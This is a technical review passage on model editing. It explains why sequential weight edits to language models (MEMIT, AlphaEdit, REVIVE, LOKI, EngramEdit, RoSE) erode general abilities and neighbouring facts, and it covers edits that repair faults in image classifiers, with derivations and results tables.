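This standard problem has an exact solution. The matrix $A = [\sqrt\lambda\, WK_0,\; WK_1]$ contains the current outputs, and $B = [\sqrt\lambda\, WK_0,\; V_1]$ contains the wanted outputs. If $BA^T = U\Sigma V^T$ is the singular value decomposition, the best rotation is $R = UV^T$.

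A rotation can't always reach the target, because it can't lengthen an output. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the old value was $(1, 1)$ and the new value was $(3, 1)$. The closest a rotation can get is about $(1.34, 0.45)$, which has the right direction but less than half the length. The method therefore relies on direction carrying most of the information in a value, and the results suggest that it often does. Across three models with 7 to 13 billion weights, Xu and colleagues report 12.08% better sequential editing performance than existing methods, with 95.73% of general abilities intact.

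MOSE also shows that a stable norm and condition number can't be enough to preserve unrelated behaviour. Xu and colleagues illustrate MOSE's principle with random rotations, which keep both quantities fixed however many are applied. But a random rotation would change the direction of nearly all of a layer's outputs, and the later layers could no longer use them. Much of MOSE's success must therefore come from the first term of its objective, which preserves the outputs for old keys.

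### Disturbed dominant directions

Zhang and colleagues argue that the damage depends on which directions of a weight matrix an edit disturbs. They call the directions with the largest singular values dominant, and support their account with three experiments on the MLP matrices of LLaMA-3 8B. They measure general abilities by scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

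They first rebuilt the matrices from their dominant parts alone. The parts that make up the top 5% of the sum of all singular values recovered 62.6% of the original performance. Most of these tasks have only two or three possible answers, so guessing may account for some of that figure.

Next, they sorted the matrices' singular directions into ten groups, each with a tenth of the total, and added random noise of the same overall size to one group at a time. Noise in the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while noise in the bottom three had little or no effect. This held whether the noise affected the input directions $v_i$ or the output directions $u_i$.

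However, equal changes in the weights don't necessarily produce equal changes in the outputs. If the keys of ordinary text lie mostly along the dominant input directions, noise in those directions would also shift ordinary outputs the most. The experiment shows that these directions are sensitive, but not whether they are special in some further way.

In the third experiment, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds and compared the dominant directions with the original ones after each round. The directions gradually rotated and were almost perpendicular to their starting positions by the last round. General abilities collapsed over the same period, but the timing didn't match exactly. Performance fell rapidly after round 10, while the overall similarity of the dominant part dropped sharply only after about round 15. With AlphaEdit, the same rotation happened more slowly, over 10,000 edits.

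Their remedy, REVIVE, removes the part of each update that touches the dominant directions. It first finds the smallest number $r$ of leading singular values that make up a chosen share of the total, usually 10%. It then writes the update in terms of the matrix's own directions,

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\,u_i v_j^T, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = u_i^T\,\Delta W\,v_j,$$

and sets $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero if $i \le r$ or $j \le r$. In a two-dimensional case with one protected direction, an update with coefficients 5 and 2 in the first row and 1 and 4 in the second would keep only the 4. A real matrix has thousands of directions, so an update can lose its dominant part and still write the fact. After filtering, an input along a protected direction gives exactly the same output as before.

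REVIVE works with any method that produces a weight change. The table gives results, in percent, for LLaMA-3 8B after 10,000 edits in rounds of 100.

| | CounterFact, reliability | CounterFact, neighbouring subjects | ZsRE, reliability | ZsRE, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0 | 89.7 | 35.7 | 31.8 |
| MEMIT | 62.3 | 48.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 62.2 | 83.5 | 32.0 |
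| RECT | 60.2 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RECT with REVIVE | 92.7 | 63.1 | 84.2 | 31.9 |
| PRUNE | 60.0 | 48.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| PRUNE with REVIVE | 80.6 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 27.7 |

Without REVIVE, AlphaEdit's performance on general tasks had collapsed completely by 8,000 edits. The methods with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of the original performance after 10,000. After 20,000 CounterFact edits, reliability was still 91.9% for MEMIT with REVIVE and 97.5% for AlphaEdit with REVIVE. REVIVE also helped MEND, which doesn't use the least-squares formula. After 1,000 single ZsRE edits to GPT-J, MEND's reliability was zero without REVIVE and 81% with it. REVIVE adds only about 16 seconds to the 814 needed for 100 edits to LLaMA-3.

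Facts close to the edits fared worse than general abilities. For MEMIT with REVIVE, the score for neighbouring subjects was still 27 points below the unedited model's. When Zhang and colleagues protected more directions, raising the protected share from 10% to 30%, this score rose to 71.9%, but reliability fell to 88.9% and generalization fell from 84.6% to 67.6%.

They acknowledge that their rule for choosing the protected directions has no theoretical guarantee of being the best, and that they studied only MLP layers. They also didn't use the newer locality measures, so many answers to unrelated questions could have changed even though the ZsRE score for those questions stayed steady.

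### Large relative changes in weak directions

Ren and colleagues look at a layer's outputs instead of its weights. They ran 100,000 text prompts through each model and recorded the layer's hidden representation for each prompt. Let $H$ be the matrix whose columns are these vectors minus their average, and let $\sigma_k$ and $u_k$ now be the singular values and output directions of $H$. A small $\sigma_k$ means the representations hardly vary along $u_k$.

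The size of this natural variation follows from the decomposition. With $n$ prompts, the squares of the components along $u_k$ add up to $\sigma_k^2$, so their root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u_k^Th_i\big)^2} = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose an edit shifts a representation by $\Delta h$. Its component along $u_k$ is $c_k = u_k^T\Delta h$. Dividing the size of this component by the natural variation gives the relative change

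$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt n} = \frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

For example, suppose $n = 10{,}000$, with $\sigma = 500$ in a strong direction and $\sigma = 0.5$ in a weak one. The natural variation is then 5 in the strong direction and 0.005 in the weak one. If an edit shifts the representation by 0.05 along both, $R$ is a negligible 0.01 in the strong direction but 10 in the weak one, meaning the shift there is ten times the usual signal. If repeated edits all push the same way, $R$ grows in proportion to their number.

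Real models have very weak directions. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 75 million times the smallest. A ratio this large is close to the limits of ordinary computer arithmetic, so the smallest values may partly reflect rounding error.

After a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, $R$ exceeded 1 in over 99.9% of directions at most of the layers that Ren and colleagues measured. Models usually work well after one such edit, so $R > 1$ is a poor sign of damage. By contrast, one MEND edit pushed $R$ above 1 in at most 14 of 4,096 directions, yet MEND ruined the same model within ten edits. The average shift at layer 30 of Llama-3.1 was 9.00 for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, although they change the weights differently, so something besides the edits may have contributed to it.

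Ren and colleagues then tested whether $R$ rises as performance falls over a sequence of edits. For each method, they took the median $R$ in each edited layer, averaged these medians, and computed the rank correlation between that average and the usual scores. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result ($p < 0.05$).

| | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | −0.86* | −0.96* | −0.77* | −0.20 |
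| Generalization | −0.86* | −0.42 | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| Locality | −0.91* | −0.73* | −0.49 | 0.03 |
| Portability | −0.86* | −0.81* | −0.66 | 0.35 |

The pattern is strong for ROME, fairly strong for MEMIT and absent for AlphaEdit. Combining the layers differently even gave AlphaEdit a significant positive correlation between $R$ and generalization (0.78). Ren and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's restrictions on its updates weaken the link. Judging by the p-values, each correlation seems to come from only nine points. $R$ and performance also both change with the number of edits, so the norm or the condition number would probably have correlated with performance too.

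Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis, and say that a large $R$ signals structural risk but does not directly imply failure. They don't assume that weak directions carry meaning or that edits concentrate in them. The theory treats the directions as fixed, which they accept only as an approximation over a few edits. The approximation can fail even sooner, because a single edit sometimes scrambled the weaker directions.

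The reported data show a clearer pattern for the strong directions. With ROME, the similarity between the ten strongest directions and their pre-editing counterparts was 0.97 after ten edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50. ROME's reliability on this model collapsed over the same range. With AlphaEdit, the similarity was still 0.96 after the full sequence of more than 1,000 edits.

### Do the strong and weak directions conflict?

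Zhang and colleagues recommend moving edits out of the dominant directions of the weights and into the weaker ones. Ren and colleagues expect the largest relative distortion in the weaker directions, but they decompose the activations that the weights produce from real text, so the two accounts need not conflict.

The two sets of directions can differ because ordinary keys vary more in some directions than in others. For example, a matrix might stretch inputs by 3 along the first axis and by 1 along the second. If the inputs typically have size 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second, the outputs have sizes 3 and 10. The second axis is then the weaker direction of the weights but the stronger direction of the activations, and both accounts would allow an edit there.

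The accounts also use different standards of harm. A shift can be very large relative to a direction's natural variation and still do no damage if no later layer uses that direction. REVIVE's results suggest that this is common, because its edits avoid the dominant weight directions entirely and general abilities mostly survive. Measuring $R$ in models edited with REVIVE would test this directly. If $R$ were large in models that still work well, the theory of weak directions would need an extra condition about which directions later layers use.

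### Intervention and correlation

| Proposed cause | Evidence from intervention | Evidence from correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Dropping small relative changes reduces the loss for a while | Edits change more of the weights as they accumulate |
| High condition number | Shrinking the update's largest singular values restores lost abilities | The condition number rises as abilities fall |
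| Norm growth | Fixing the length of new values delays collapse | The norm rises as editing success falls |
| Disturbed dominant directions | Noise there does the most harm, and keeping edits out prevents collapse | The directions rotate as abilities fall |
| Weak directions | None | $R$ rises as performance falls with ROME and MEMIT, but not clearly with AlphaEdit |

The remedies overlap more than they appear to in the table, because each one changes several quantities at once. PRUNE lowers the norm of the edited matrix along with its condition number. REVIVE also prevents most of the norm growth. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm from 106 to 20,947, but only to 163 with REVIVE. A remedy's success therefore doesn't establish that the explanation behind it is right.

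The noise experiment separates the effect of a weight change's size from that of its direction better than the remedies do. Zhang and colleagues added the same amount of noise to each group of directions, and the harm still depended heavily on which group they disturbed, so the size of a weight change can't explain the damage by itself.

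## Can edits be kept away from what unrelated inputs use?

An edit can avoid most of what unrelated inputs use, but not all of it. AlphaEdit, the best-known method for this, limits each weight change to directions that keys from ordinary inputs hardly occupy. In some models it preserves general abilities through thousands of edits. However, answers about neighbouring subjects still change, and the new fact can be harder to elicit with a reworded prompt.

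### Projecting an edit onto unused directions

ROME and MEMIT are designed to keep changes to ordinary outputs small. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to prevent them. Let the columns of $K_0$ be 100,000 keys recorded from Wikipedia facts. A change $\Delta$ to the weights $W$ leaves the outputs for these keys unchanged if $\Delta K_0 = 0$, because $(W + \Delta)K_0$ then equals $WK_0$.

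To find such changes, split the matrix $K_0K_0^T$ into perpendicular directions $u_i$:

$$K_0K_0^T = \sum_i s_i\,u_iu_i^T.$$

Each eigenvalue $s_i$ is the sum of the recorded keys' squared components along $u_i$. If $s_i$ is zero, no recorded key has any component in that direction. These unused directions make up the null space, and the matrix that projects onto them is

$$P = \sum_{i:\,s_i = 0} u_iu_i^T.$$

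Multiplying a key by $P$ keeps its part along the unused directions and removes the rest. Since $PK_0 = 0$, any weight change of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the outputs for all recorded keys unchanged.

AlphaEdit then looks for the best change of this form. Let $K_1$ hold the keys of the new facts, $R$ the gaps between their target values and current values, and $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits. The method minimizes

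$$\|\Delta P K_1 - R\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2.$$

The first term writes the new facts, the second protects earlier edits and the third keeps the change small. Write $D = \Delta P$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(DK_1 - R)K_1^TP + DK_pK_p^TP + D = 0,$$

and collecting the terms in $D$ gives the update:

$$D = RK_1^TP\,\big(K_1K_1^TP + K_pK_p^TP + I\big)^{-1}.$$

The projection doesn't depend on the facts, so a maintainer computes it once per model. For a single fact with no earlier edits, the formula reduces to

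$$D = \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(Pk)^T}{1 + \|Pk\|^2}.$$

This has the same form as the single-fact version of MEMIT's update, with $Pk$ in place of $C^{-1}k$.

A three-dimensional example shows the protection and its price. Suppose the third entry of every ordinary key is zero, so $P$ keeps only the third entry. Let the new fact's key be $(1, 1, 2)$ and the gap be $(5, 0)$. Then $Pk = (0, 0, 2)$, the denominator is $1 + 4 = 5$, and

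$$D = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}5\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

An ordinary key such as $(2, 1, 0)$ gives the same output as before. The edited key's output moves by 4 instead of the desired 5, because the third term of the objective limits the change. If the subject's key had been $(1, 1, 0)$, $Pk$ would have been zero and the method couldn't have written the fact.

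### When "unused" means "little used"

Real keys rarely leave a direction completely unused, so the eigenvalues are seldom exactly zero. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is at most $10^{-2}$. With a threshold $\tau$, the guarantee becomes a bound on the recorded keys' total squared shift:

$$\|DK_0\|^2 = \sum_i s_i\,\|Du_i\|^2 \le \tau\,\|D\|^2.$$

The same relation holds for averages. In the example, suppose the third entry of ordinary keys has a mean square of 0.01, or a typical size of 0.1. The edit then shifts ordinary outputs by about 0.2, which is 4% of the gap. One shift of this size may be harmless, but the bound rises as the accumulated change grows. A higher threshold constrains edits less but lets them affect ordinary outputs more.

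The bound also covers only the recorded keys. Facts missing from the Wikipedia sample are unprotected unless their keys resemble those in the sample.

### Results at 2,000 edits and beyond

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Model and method | Reliability (%) | Generalization (%) | Neighbouring subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
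| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| RECT | 98.8 | 86.6 | 72.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit did best on every measure in the table, and its advantage was largest on Llama 3. Llama 3 kept its scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, whereas the other methods had brought those scores close to zero by 2,000 edits. Adding AlphaEdit's projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT improved their editing scores by 28% on average and their general-ability scores by 43%.

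Even so, the score for neighbouring subjects fell by 22 points on Llama 3, although in theory outputs for preserved knowledge should not change. Under the single-fact formula, the output for a neighbour with key $q$ shifts in proportion to $(Pk)^Tq$. The keys for two physicists may overlap in directions that most text hardly uses, and the projection does not separate them.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) independently tested AlphaEdit in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. Their reliability, generalization and neighbour scores closely matched the originals at 2,000 edits, and they then continued to 10,000. The table gives reliability on CounterFact, where guessing would score 50%.

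| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe. The standard errors imply that the last column covers all 10,000 edits, so the model would have had to regain thousands of facts. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation, and the uniform drop at 5,000 edits could also be one.

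The decline is clearer on general benchmarks. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe, although none of the edits concerned refusals.

The method worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, where reliability reached 99.8% and the score for neighbouring subjects fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Gemma 2 2B, reliability was 45%. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP layer's output after the edited matrix, which may break the assumption that a weight change adds directly to the hidden state. The method also failed on Phi-3, but that model's score was near chance before editing, so the test may not have worked properly.

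Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when their probability-based scores matched the original paper's. They couldn't establish whether the published code or the editing itself caused the incoherence.

### Why one batch does less damage than many single edits

The original tests applied 2,000 edits in 20 weight updates. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made one edit per update, and both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits. When the researchers edited 10,000 facts in a single batch, the edits worked and the model kept its general abilities.

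They show that a sequential editor can reproduce the batch result exactly, without storing the past facts. Let $W_0$ be the original matrix and $r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$ the gap for fact $i$ in the original model. After $t$ facts, MEMIT's batch solution is

$$\Delta_t = B_tA_t^{-1}, \qquad A_t = \lambda C + \sum_{i=1}^t k_ik_i^T, \qquad B_t = \sum_{i=1}^t r_ik_i^T.$$

A new fact with key $k$ and gap $r$ adds $kk^T$ to $A_t$ and $rk^T$ to $B_t$. Therefore

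$$\Delta_{t+1}A_{t+1} = \Delta_tA_t + rk^T = \Delta_t(A_{t+1} - kk^T) + rk^T,$$

and multiplying by $A_{t+1}^{-1}$ gives the sequential rule:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + (r - \Delta_tk)\,k^TA_{t+1}^{-1}.$$

The term $-\Delta_tk$ subtracts the change that earlier edits have already made to the output for this key. The matrix $A_{t+1}$ limits the update in proportion to everything the layer must now preserve, including earlier edits.

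Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between the methods to how fast the weights can grow. As a one-dimensional example, suppose every edit has key 1 and the same gap $r$, and ordinary text has weight 1. An editor that doesn't account for earlier edits, like plain MEMIT, adds $r/2$ each time, or $500r$ after 1,000 edits. If the editor counts earlier keys but doesn't subtract earlier changes, edit number $t$ adds $r/(t+1)$, for a total of about $6.5r$. Under the batch-equivalent rule, the total after $t$ edits is $rt/(t+1)$, which never exceeds $r$. For the general case, Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds that grow linearly for the first method, logarithmically for the second, and not at all for the third.

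They place AlphaEdit in the middle group. But AlphaEdit's published formula measures each gap from the current weights, which has the same effect as subtracting earlier changes. A more important difference may be that the new method takes every key and target value from the original model. Existing methods usually search for them in a model that earlier edits have altered, which exposes these methods to the feedback loop between values and weights.

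The bounds also assume that keys and gaps stay below a fixed size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails near collapse, when both can grow with the weights. The bounds are therefore more useful for ranking the methods than for explaining the final explosion. The methods ranked the same way in the experiments. Adding limits such as RECT or PRUNE to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits postponed failure by only a few hundred edits.

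The table gives percentages for the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B. The last two columns show results on two general tests, MMLU and a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset and edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | MMLU | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 83.5 |
| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 80.5 |
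| ZsRE, 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 | 82.5 |
| ZsRE, 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 | 83.0 |

General abilities declined by at most three points between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, a strong result for single-edit updates. The locality scores on CounterFact are less reassuring. Over the same range, the model lost a fifth of the answers it still had right after 1,000 edits. These scores count only the model's top answer, which is a stricter test than the usual comparison of two probabilities. Without the unedited model's score, they don't show how much locality fell over the first 1,000 edits.

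Exact equivalence also has practical limits. Rounding errors build up when the editor repeatedly updates the inverse of $A_t$, and final reliability on CounterFact was then 81.2% instead of 91.3%. Recomputing the solution from the original weights at each step removed the error but meant losing the shortcut that made the method fast. With the shortcut, 10,000 edits to Llama 3 took 9 hours, while AlphaEdit took 18. The proof also requires separate targets for each layer, so it doesn't cover MEMIT's original layer-by-layer procedure.

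### Finding unused directions without stored data

AlphaEdit needs keys from ordinary text, which take many hours to collect. LOKI, by Eskandar and colleagues, takes its protected directions from the weight matrix instead. In Llama 3 8B, the edited matrix maps a vector of 14,336 numbers to one of 4,096, so at least 10,240 independent input directions have no effect on its output. LOKI restricts its changes to those directions by projecting each gradient step onto them.

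The justification is that gradient training builds the matrix out of the keys it receives, so the trained matrix should ignore any direction that no training key uses. This doesn't guarantee the converse, which protection requires, that ordinary keys don't use the directions the matrix ignores. The earlier work on rank-one edits showed that keys for different subjects can differ along ignored directions. Eskandar and colleagues found that LOKI's directions overlap with AlphaEdit's more than random ones do, so the substitute is reasonable but imperfect.

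It worked well in their ZsRE tests. The scores below are shares between 0 and 1, after 1,000 edits made one at a time.

| | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B, LOKI | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, LOKI | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

LOKI also chooses which layers to edit for each fact, using a statistical measure of how strongly a layer's activity depends on the input and the output. On Llama 3, removing the projection cut locality from 0.88 to 0.49, while removing the layer selection mainly hurt reliability and generalization, so the projection provided most of the protection. After 75 edits to GPT-J on a dataset of recent facts, however, LOKI's locality was 0.81, against 0.97 for AlphaEdit. The main experiments measured locality rather than skills such as arithmetic.

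### Giving facts their own place in the architecture

Both projections search for spare capacity in a matrix that every input uses. Some newer models have a separate memory that only certain inputs activate. At each position, the model looks up a learned vector, or embedding, for each short run of tokens, or n-gram, that ends there, such as "of Alex". DeepSeek's Engram architecture works this way, and switching off its memory harms factual recall much more than understanding of a passage in the prompt.

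Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, change only these embeddings. The model first writes several rewordings of the new fact. A gradient search then finds one vector $\delta$ that, when added to the memory's output at the subject, produces the new answer for all of them. Finally, the method spreads this change over the embeddings that the rewordings activate. If $u_j$ is the change to embedding $j$, it minimizes

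$$\sum_{p}\Big\|\sum_{j \in p} u_j - \delta_p\Big\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j\|u_j\|^2,$$

where $p$ runs over all the rewordings in the batch, $j \in p$ means that wording $p$ activates embedding $j$, and $\delta_p$ is the vector found for that wording's fact. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or frequent n-grams, which many unrelated inputs share. For example, suppose a prompt activates a common n-gram with penalty 1 and a rare one with penalty 0.1. The solution puts 10/12 of the desired change into the rare embedding and 1/12 into the common one.

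If an input activates none of the edited embeddings, its output stays exactly the same, which neither AlphaEdit nor LOKI can guarantee. However, these models use hashed tables of limited size, so different n-grams can share stored numbers.

On CounterFact, EngramEdit reached 99.5% reliability and 97.0% generalization, while the score for neighbouring subjects fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. Plain fine-tuning of the memory at the subject's position protected neighbours equally well but reached only 59.1% generalization. The separate memory therefore seems to provide much of the protection, while the rewordings and joint solution seem to improve generalization. Accuracy on unrelated ZsRE questions fell slightly, from 41.6% to 38.3%. Cai and colleagues also report that general abilities changed little over long sequences of edits.

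EngramEdit works only on models that have this kind of memory. Besides Engram itself, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use the design. The method can't edit GPT-J, Llama 3 or the other ordinary transformers that most of the evidence on editing comes from.

### What protection costs the new fact

An edit that relies on rare directions has less effect when a reworded prompt's key has a smaller component along them. In the three-dimensional example, AlphaEdit moved the output for $(1, 1, 2)$ by 4. If a rewording changes the key to $(1, 1, 1)$, the two entries that ordinary text uses stay the same, but the output moves by only 2, and the model may return to its old answer.

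Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, find a similar problem with the key covariance in MEMIT's formula. They edited several facts about the same subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters, then asked about them with prompts phrased as instructions. The subject's keys had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 across wordings, but $C^{-1}$ magnifies differences along rare directions, so a small change in the key produced a large change in the output.

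They compared this change with the amount of random noise that could be added to the new value before the model stopped giving the new answer. This tolerance averaged 92.9 for separate facts but 23.3 for several facts that shared one value, just below the average change of 26.1 caused by rewording. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the change to 17.4. The covariance was therefore only part of the problem, since the tolerance for separate facts was well above the change with either matrix.

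Their method, RoSE, makes this replacement and uses many wordings of the facts to search for each value. The table gives percentages on instruction-style questions. MEMIT-Merge is a version of MEMIT that finds one shared value for all the facts about a subject.

| | Qwen2.5 7B, reliability | Qwen2.5 7B, locality | Llama 3.1 8B, reliability | Llama 3.1 8B, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.0 | 64.3 | 22.4 | 65.3 |
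| MEMIT | 50.5 | 63.6 | 35.9 | 65.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 63.5 | 34.3 | 65.2 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 63.8 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 64.8 |

Locality hardly differed between the methods, but reliability on Llama 3.1 ranged from 34% to 87%. AlphaEdit looked almost perfectly safe on that model partly because many of its edits had no effect on the questions. But some of its failures come from conflicts between facts that share a key, so the table doesn't show how much the projection alone reduces reliability.

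Liu and colleagues go further and call the covariance redundant, because the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.04 in one comparison. For keys of equal length, an edit without $C$ would move an unrelated subject's output by about 4% of the gap. This fits RoSE's small loss of locality here, but such shifts could add up over thousands of edits. RoSE also has to receive all the new facts about a subject together. These results therefore don't show that an editor could safely drop the covariance during sequential editing, where unrelated inputs need the most protection.

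## What happens to clean inputs when an edit repairs a fault?

An edit can repair a fault in an image classifier with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures, meaning those without the corruption that causes the fault. In the best published results, overall accuracy falls by about 0.2 percentage points or less. But that figure is an average across classes, and accuracy can fall much more in the class that the repair concerns. Edited classifiers also tend to perform worse on blurred or otherwise degraded pictures.

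### Correcting one picture

In 2020, Sinitsin and colleagues measured this cost as drawdown, the average absolute change in a classifier's error rate on the whole test set after an edit that changes its label for one picture. Plain gradient descent had a drawdown of 3.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, so each edit changed the number of errors on the 10,000 test pictures by about 380 on average.

Drawdown depended heavily on which layers the edit could change. The classifier, ResNet-18, has four main groups of layers. With the optimizer that did the least harm, drawdown was 22.8 points when the edit changed only the first group and 1.77 points when it changed only the third. Accuracy fell most on pictures from the edited picture's original class, so the harm was mainly to inputs similar to the edited one, as it is in language models.

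The special training adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. One applies when a few gradient steps fail to produce the new label, and the other grows with the change in predictions for other pictures. Giving the second penalty ten times more weight lowered drawdown by 0.21 points, from 0.86 to 0.65, but the network's error rate before any edit rose by 0.9 points, from 6.3% to 7.2%.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fine-tuning an existing ResNet-18 to prepare it for editing cut its drawdown from 3.89 points to 0.57, but only when a new layer was added to hold the edits. When the edits changed an existing group of layers instead, drawdown was still 3.78 points.

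Most of the random labels assigned in these edits were wrong, so the edits were not repairs. For a more realistic test, Sinitsin and colleagues edited networks to give the correct labels for photographs that classifiers nearly always get wrong. Drawdown was 0.31 points for the prepared network, compared with 0.57 for random labels. For a network with the extra layer but no training for edits, it was 1.62 points, compared with 2.80. Correct labels therefore caused a little over half as much drawdown as random ones, perhaps because the network usually already ranks the correct class among its hundred most likely.

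### Rewriting a rule from one example

Correcting pictures one by one is slow if they all fail for the same reason, so Santurkar and colleagues edited the rule behind the errors. Their classifier often failed to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van and replaced the road with snow. The keys were the edited layer's inputs for the snowy area, and the values were its outputs for the same area of the original photograph. A rank-one update then made the layer treat snow as road. The classifier made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same example didn't help.

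This edit is most likely to harm accuracy on pictures in which snow belongs, such as photographs of skis. Of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's test set, 246 contain snow. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three pictures. Three is too few to estimate the harm precisely, but accuracy on the snow pictures is a better test of side effects than accuracy on the whole set. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that the edit would be a mistake if some classes could not be recognised without the snow.

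In a larger study, they used software to alter one element in many pictures, for instance by making wheels look wooden. They scored each method by the share of the resulting errors that it removed:

$$\frac{N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}}.$$

The score is the percentage by which an edit reduces errors. If wooden wheels cause 50 errors and 40 remain after the edit, the score is 20%. If the number rises to 60, the score is −20%. With only three example pairs, all from one class, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 points. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

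In this larger study, ordinary test accuracy never fell by more than 0.25% because Santurkar and colleagues considered only layers and other settings that kept the loss within that limit. Their finding is therefore how many errors editing could remove within the limit, rather than how small the loss on clean pictures was. They report that changing the limit made little difference.

"Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules" also describes a repair to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP classified household objects as iPods when a piece of paper with the word "iPod" was attached to them. One edit, which mapped the written word to a blank area, removed all of these errors. Fine-tuning removed many of them too, but it either lowered accuracy on pictures of real iPods or made the model associate the word with a different class.

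### Degraded pictures and blended weights

An edit can leave a classifier's ordinary test accuracy unchanged but make it less robust to damaged images. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, edited several image models and tested them on ImageNet pictures with blur, weather effects and other damage. Every editing method they tried lowered accuracy on these pictures. The rank-one method used for the snow edit lowered it less than gradient training of a single layer did, at every severity of damage.

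They compared each edited model with the original on the same degraded pictures, which fairly tests the total loss. However, they didn't subtract any loss on undamaged pictures, so part of the drop may be an ordinary loss of accuracy rather than extra fragility. Their evidence that the repairs themselves are fragile is weaker. Edited models did worse on pictures with artificially altered elements (like those in Santurkar and colleagues' larger study) when those pictures were also degraded, but degradation makes almost any classifier worse.

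Brown and colleagues also tried to recover some of the loss by blending the original weights $W$ with the edited weights $W'$:

$$(1-\alpha)W + \alpha W' = W + \alpha(W' - W).$$

The blend is the original model at $\alpha = 0$ and the fully edited model at $\alpha = 1$. If the edit changed one matrix, the blend moves each of that matrix's outputs $\alpha$ times as far as the full edit would. Lowering $\alpha$ therefore weakens the repair and the side effects together, much as raising $\lambda$ does in MEMIT.

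Accuracy doesn't have to change in proportion to the shift in class scores, because a prediction changes only when the shift is large enough to put another class first. As $\alpha$ increased, accuracy on the edited task generally rose and accuracy on ImageNet generally fell. The curves were roughly concave, so an equal blend of the two models usually scored higher than the average of their separate scores. A maintainer can choose $\alpha$ after the edit, without further training.

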